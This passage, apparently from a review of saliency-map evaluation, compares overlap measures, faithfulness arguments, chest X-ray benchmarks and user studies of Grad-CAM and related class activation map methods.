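The *pointing game* checks only the brightest pixel of the map. A pixel inside the marked region counts as a hit, and the result is the share of images with a hit. The *energy pointing game* uses the whole map and measures how much of its total value lies inside the region. *Intersection over union* (IoU) compares two shapes, so the tester first has to turn the map into a shape by keeping every pixel above a threshold. With L for the map after ReLU, G for the marked region and t for the threshold as a fraction of the maximum,

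$$\text{Energy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} L(p)}{\sum_p L(p)}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap G|}{|B \cup G|}, \qquad B = \{\, p : L(p) \ge t \max L \,\}$$

The toy train map is [2 0 / 8 4] after ReLU, and the carriage fills the top row. The brightest cell is in the bottom row, so it counts as a miss, and the energy score is 2 / 14, or 0.14. With a threshold of half the maximum, only the bottom row remains and the IoU is 0. With a threshold of 20% of the maximum, the top left cell also remains and the IoU rises to 1 / 4.

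The threshold can also determine which of two maps scores higher. Suppose an object fills 8 of 16 cells. A compact map has a value of 1 in one of those cells, 0.4 in the other seven and 0 in the background. A diffuse map has a value of 1 in one object cell, and 0.6 in the other seven and in four background cells. At a threshold of 0.5, the compact map keeps only one cell and has an IoU of 0.13, while the diffuse map has an IoU of 0.67. At 0.3, the compact map has an IoU of 1 and the diffuse map still has 0.67.

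Results on real photographs show the same conflict. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues computed all three measures for 1,401 PASCAL VOC photographs, using a threshold of half the maximum for IoU. The table gives the results for five of their ten maps, in percent.

| Map | Pointing game | Energy (median) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 94.7 | 78.3 | 26.1 |
| HiResCAM | 91.4 | 73.0 | 34.8 |
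| Grad-CAM | 89.0 | 71.2 | 37.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 88.2 | 64.5 | 42.8 |
| LayerCAM | 84.8 | 60.9 | 39.8 |

The map that did best on the first two measures had the lowest IoU of the five. The marked boxes covered 44.4% of the picture on average, so a broad map filled more of each box. For objects that covered less than 10% of the picture, SVD-Fusion CAM had the highest IoU of all ten maps.

Large boxes also make hits easier. A randomly chosen pixel would fall inside these boxes about 44% of the time, so Grad-CAM's 89% hit rate is only about twice the chance rate. On brain scans its hit rate was 19.9%, but the tumours covered only 3.3% of the image, so this was about six times the chance rate.

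The usual pointing game tests only classes that are in the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues added a test for absent classes. They made a map for each of a network's top five predictions and rejected a prediction if the map's highest value was below a threshold. Correctly rejecting an absent class counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.6%, compared with 60.3% for an earlier method called c-MWP. This version uses the absolute size of the map's values, which the finished heatmap does not show.

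### The dispute over faithfulness

Overlap measures are easy to compute, and two testers with the same outlines and threshold will get the same result. They also don't require choosing a fill for masked pixels. If the aim is to find objects without paying people to outline thousands of training images, overlap is exactly what the user wants to measure.

Draelos and Carin argue that a heatmap's faithfulness would have to be judged against the regions the network used, which may lie outside the marked object. Nobody can draw these regions by hand, and if people could, they would not need an explanation method. Draelos and Carin make the same objection to asking people how well a heatmap fits an object, since this amounts to estimating the IoU by eye.

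The paper's objection to using ordinary object outlines is sound, and its own experiment supports it. But its conclusion that only a proof can establish faithfulness is too strong, because planted shortcuts can provide partial ground truth without a proof.

One comparison of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM used two networks for which HiResCAM provably gives each cell's exact contribution. Each method was given the threshold with the best IoU for each class and network, so a poor choice of threshold could not explain the results. Grad-CAM still had the higher average IoU, with 31.8% against 29.1% on the altered ResNet-34 and 29.4% against 28.9% on the altered DenseNet-121. Ranking the two by IoU would therefore have favoured Grad-CAM, the less faithful method.

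The advantage varied by class. On the DenseNet, HiResCAM did better for nine of the 20 classes, including birds (31.4% against 25.4% for Grad-CAM). The overall figures average over every labelled object class in every image, so common classes count for more. People are one such class, and on the ResNet Grad-CAM scored 29.4% for them against HiResCAM's 23.5%.

Draelos and Carin suspected that Grad-CAM spreads its maps beyond the regions the network used, which would help it cover whole objects. To see how the maps looked to people, they showed crowd workers pairs of maps for 250 image-class combinations, without saying which method had made which map. The workers judged which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which focused more on the named object, or called the two equal. Five workers answered each question, giving 3,750 judgements from 42 people.

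Workers judged Grad-CAM's map smoother more often than HiResCAM's for all 20 classes, more focused for 18 and bigger for 16. For sofas, they judged Grad-CAM's map more focused in 80% of cases and HiResCAM's in 13%. Potted plants were an exception. For these, workers judged HiResCAM's map bigger in 68% of cases and slightly more focused. In general, people thought Grad-CAM's map fitted the object better, although it is the less faithful of the two.

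A method can locate objects well without using the class score. On the 172 confident images in the colonoscopy study, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco found that the brightest point was inside the polyp 95.9% of the time for Eigen-CAM, 94.2% for HiResCAM and 49.4% for Grad-CAM. Because Eigen-CAM does not use the class score, its accuracy is little help in explaining why the classifier chose "polyp" over "no polyp".

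Draelos and Carin take HiResCAM's low IoU as a sign that both of their networks made some use of the background, because HiResCAM is faithful for those networks. They may be right, but a low IoU alone does not show this. A network that recognised a dog entirely from its head would also have a low IoU, and coarse cells lower the IoU further. The energy score distinguishes these cases better, because a map confined to the head would score close to 1.

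### Chest X-rays

Medical images allow class activation maps to be compared with the annotations of experts, who also disagree with one another. Saporta, Gui and colleagues, in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), used X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding as the reference. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, so that human performance could be scored on the same test.

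Grad-CAM with a DenseNet-121 generally did best among the combinations of seven heatmap methods and three network designs. Its IoU was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' on average, and its pointing-game hit rate was 29.4% lower. These figures cover only findings that the classifier had detected, so missed diagnoses do not lower the maps' scores.

The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists varied by finding. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% lower than the radiologists'. Small, elongated and irregular findings were the hardest. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), but its hit rate was not significantly higher than theirs for any finding. A broad map may score well on findings whose edges experts draw differently.

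High accuracy did not guarantee a well-placed map. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.969 for detecting support devices such as tubes, but Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases.

Saporta and colleagues caution that poor localisation could come from either the classifier or the heatmap method. For the DenseNet, Grad-CAM's weights were provably exact if the maps came from the layer that feeds its global average pooling, as is usual. The shortfall would then come mainly from the coarse grid and from evidence outside the outlines, and weighting the channels differently would not remove it.

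Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) still found the gap in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from another American hospital and tested them on 520 of the findings radiologists marked in the earlier benchmark. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. Both networks are older designs, so the result does not show how well maps from the best current medical models would do.

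Results again varied widely between findings. With the DenseNet, Grad-CAM located 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied the training images, but only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening at two hospitals in Hanoi. An enlarged heart is easy to locate with a coarse map because it is big and always in much the same place.

Other studies compare maps with where people look. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, tracked the eyes of five radiologists reading chest X-rays. On one measure, the heatmaps agreed with a radiologist's gaze about as well as the radiologists agreed with one another. Selvaraju and colleagues found a much weaker match for a network that answers questions about pictures, with a rank correlation of 0.136 between Grad-CAM maps and the regions people looked at.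 Neither result shows whether the maps were faithful to the network, because a network can reach the same answer as a person from different evidence.

### Training networks to produce better-placed maps

Some developers change how a network is trained so that its maps fall on the right region more often. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) examined one such method on 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients. During training, the method rewards the network if the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped scan matches the flipped or cropped map of the original. It does not use the tumour outlines, so any improvement in the maps' overlap with them is a side effect.

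They trained a ResNet-50 with and without this reward on five different splits of the patients, and the table gives the averages. IROF, the last measure, removes whole regions of the image in order of their map values.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the added reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game ↑ | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Energy inside the tumour ↑ | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion ↑ | 0.73 | 0.78 |
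| Deletion ↓ | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF ↑ | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both overlap measures improved clearly. Insertion improved too, but deletion got worse and IROF did not change. The changes in insertion and deletion were smaller than the variation between patient splits. Akter and colleagues conclude that better overlap should not count as better faithfulness, and recommend reporting the two separately.

Their conclusion is right, but the ablation scores support it only weakly because they come from two different networks. A network that loses confidence quickly on damaged scans will get different scores even if its maps are equally faithful. The maps also came from the last stage of a ResNet-50, where Grad-CAM is normally exact for the cells before ReLU. The added reward would then have changed what the network did, but could not have made Grad-CAM more faithful to it.

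That change could still be useful. A classifier that relies more on the tumour may work better at a new hospital, especially since earlier work showed that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour. Accuracy was 93.6% without the reward and 94.9% with it, but Akter and colleagues do not treat this difference as evidence of an improvement. Testing the networks on scans from elsewhere would show whether the classifier with better-placed maps is also more reliable.

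### Trust in a classifier

Heatmaps can make people trust a classifier more without helping them tell its correct predictions from its mistakes. A useful map should raise trust in correct predictions and lower it in incorrect ones. The two user studies in the original Grad-CAM paper did not test whether its maps do this.

Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs with two kinds of object and asked 43 online workers which of the two a heatmap showed. Workers were right 61.2% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4% with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would give about 50%, so Guided Grad-CAM helped only modestly. Being able to tell which class a map belongs to is necessary for a good explanation but far from sufficient.

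In the other experiment, 54 workers saw heatmaps from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16 for images that both networks had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that their maps help people place trust in the better network. But workers already showed most of this preference when they saw guided backpropagation images, which hardly change when the network's weights are randomised. The study also compared only two networks, so workers may simply have preferred the look of VGG-16's heatmaps. Every prediction was correct, so the study could not test whether workers would distrust a wrong one. Both studies used Guided Grad-CAM, not the plain Grad-CAM maps that most people see.

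In the same paper, Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find gender bias in a classifier trained to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from an image search. The maps showed that the classifier relied on faces and hairstyles, and it misclassified several female doctors and male nurses. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

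This is a good example of developers using a map to identify a possible fault, then confirming and fixing it. However, the study had no control condition, and counting errors separately for men and women would probably have revealed the same problem.

### Predicting what a classifier will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output on new images, including its mistakes. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output on seven new images. Hiding the heatmaps during the test forced participants to learn a general rule instead of reading the answer off the map.

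One group saw no heatmaps. Another saw maps of what stands out to the human eye, which do not depend on the classifier. This group controlled for the possibility that any heatmap makes people pay closer attention. *Utility* is a group's accuracy divided by that of the group without heatmaps, so a value above 1 means the maps helped. Each group had about 30 people.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
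|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Classifier-blind control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Half of its predictions in the experiment were wrong, so recognising the animal did not help participants predict its output. In the last session, participants who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the classifier's outputs correctly, against 62.9% for those who had seen none. This is some of the best evidence that activation maps can help people, and extra attention is unlikely to explain the result because the control group scored low.

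The leaf classifier separated two plant families that non-experts cannot easily tell apart. Grad-CAM's benefit on this task was not statistically significant, while three pixel-level methods had slightly larger, statistically significant effects. The methods' scores are too close to conclude that Grad-CAM was worse, though its maps may be too coarse to capture leaf veins and edges.

In the fox task, participants had to predict whether a ResNet-50 would label an animal a kit fox or a red fox, and half of the model's answers were wrong. No method helped them. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show *where* the evidence is but not *what* it is. Viewers can easily name snow once a map highlights it, but they cannot tell from a highlighted ear whether the network responded to its length, shape or colour. Consistent with this, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked similar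 in the two classes.

Methods with better deletion scores were not more useful to people, and if anything were slightly less so. The comparison covered only six methods and three tasks, one of which showed no benefit, so it is thin evidence for a negative relationship. It does show that a good deletion score doesn't guarantee that people will learn anything from the map.

### Catching a classifier's errors

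People often have to decide whether to accept a single prediction. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave this task to 320 online participants. Each saw a photograph with a ResNet-34's top prediction and confidence, and decided whether the prediction was right. A third of the photographs in the pool were correctly classified, a third were misclassified, and a third had been subtly altered to make the network misclassify them.

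Some participants saw nothing else. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from another explanation method called Extremal Perturbation, a map of prominent objects made without using the classifier, or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| Shown with the guess and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
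| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Classifier-blind object map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference on either dataset. On ImageNet, it was no better than a map unrelated to the classifier, and significantly worse than the similar images. On dog breeds, which most people know less well, Extremal Perturbation and the similar images made decisions significantly worse.

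The results are more favourable for unaltered photographs. Nguyen and colleagues weighted these results to match the usual mix of easy and hard images. On ImageNet, people who saw only the classifier's guess and confidence were right 84.8% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the best heatmap group. Accepting or rejecting guesses automatically by their confidence was right 80.8% of the time. But the classifier-blind maps also helped, so some of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object rather than from revealing anything about the network.

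For altered dog photographs, explanations tended to make people accept the network's wrong answers, because the heatmap usually highlighted the dog's body, which looked reasonable whatever breed the network had named.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether a map's overlap with the marked object predicted people's accuracy. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation with accuracy was 0.22 for IoU and 0.21 for the pointing game. It was close to zero for Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets. These correlations cover only correctly classified photographs, so they do not show whether badly placed maps help people notice errors.

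Experts did no better with Grad-CAM. Five machine-learning researchers who used it were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for six who saw similar images. The groups were very small and none worked without explanations, so the result only weakly suggests that familiarity with the method does not solve the problem.

Chapagai and colleagues asked whether software could use the maps to catch errors when a classifier moves to a new hospital. Between 47% and 66% of the findings their classifiers reported were wrong. For each reported finding, the team measured how concentrated the map was on the chest compared with a uniform map. They calculated how often a correct report scored higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM with the DenseNet.

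| Test images from | Concentration on the chest | Classifier's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Confidence was a better signal of false alarms than map concentration in every case. In Hanoi, keeping the more confident half of the DenseNet's reports cut the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it to 50.3%.

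Combining map concentration with confidence did not help either. At the training hospital, more concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors once confidence was taken into account, so the error detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, more concentrated maps were associated with fewer errors, and including the maps made the detector worse.

Chapagai and colleagues' explanation is that a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence for a disease, and that this evidence is usually in the chest, just as it is for a correct report. But their measure is crude, because a map that highlighted the wrong lung would score as high as one that highlighted the correct lung, and a radiologist might notice the difference.

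The paper did not test how radiologists would use the maps. It cites a randomised study in which a systematically biased model harmed clinicians' decisions, and showing them explanations did not offset that harm.
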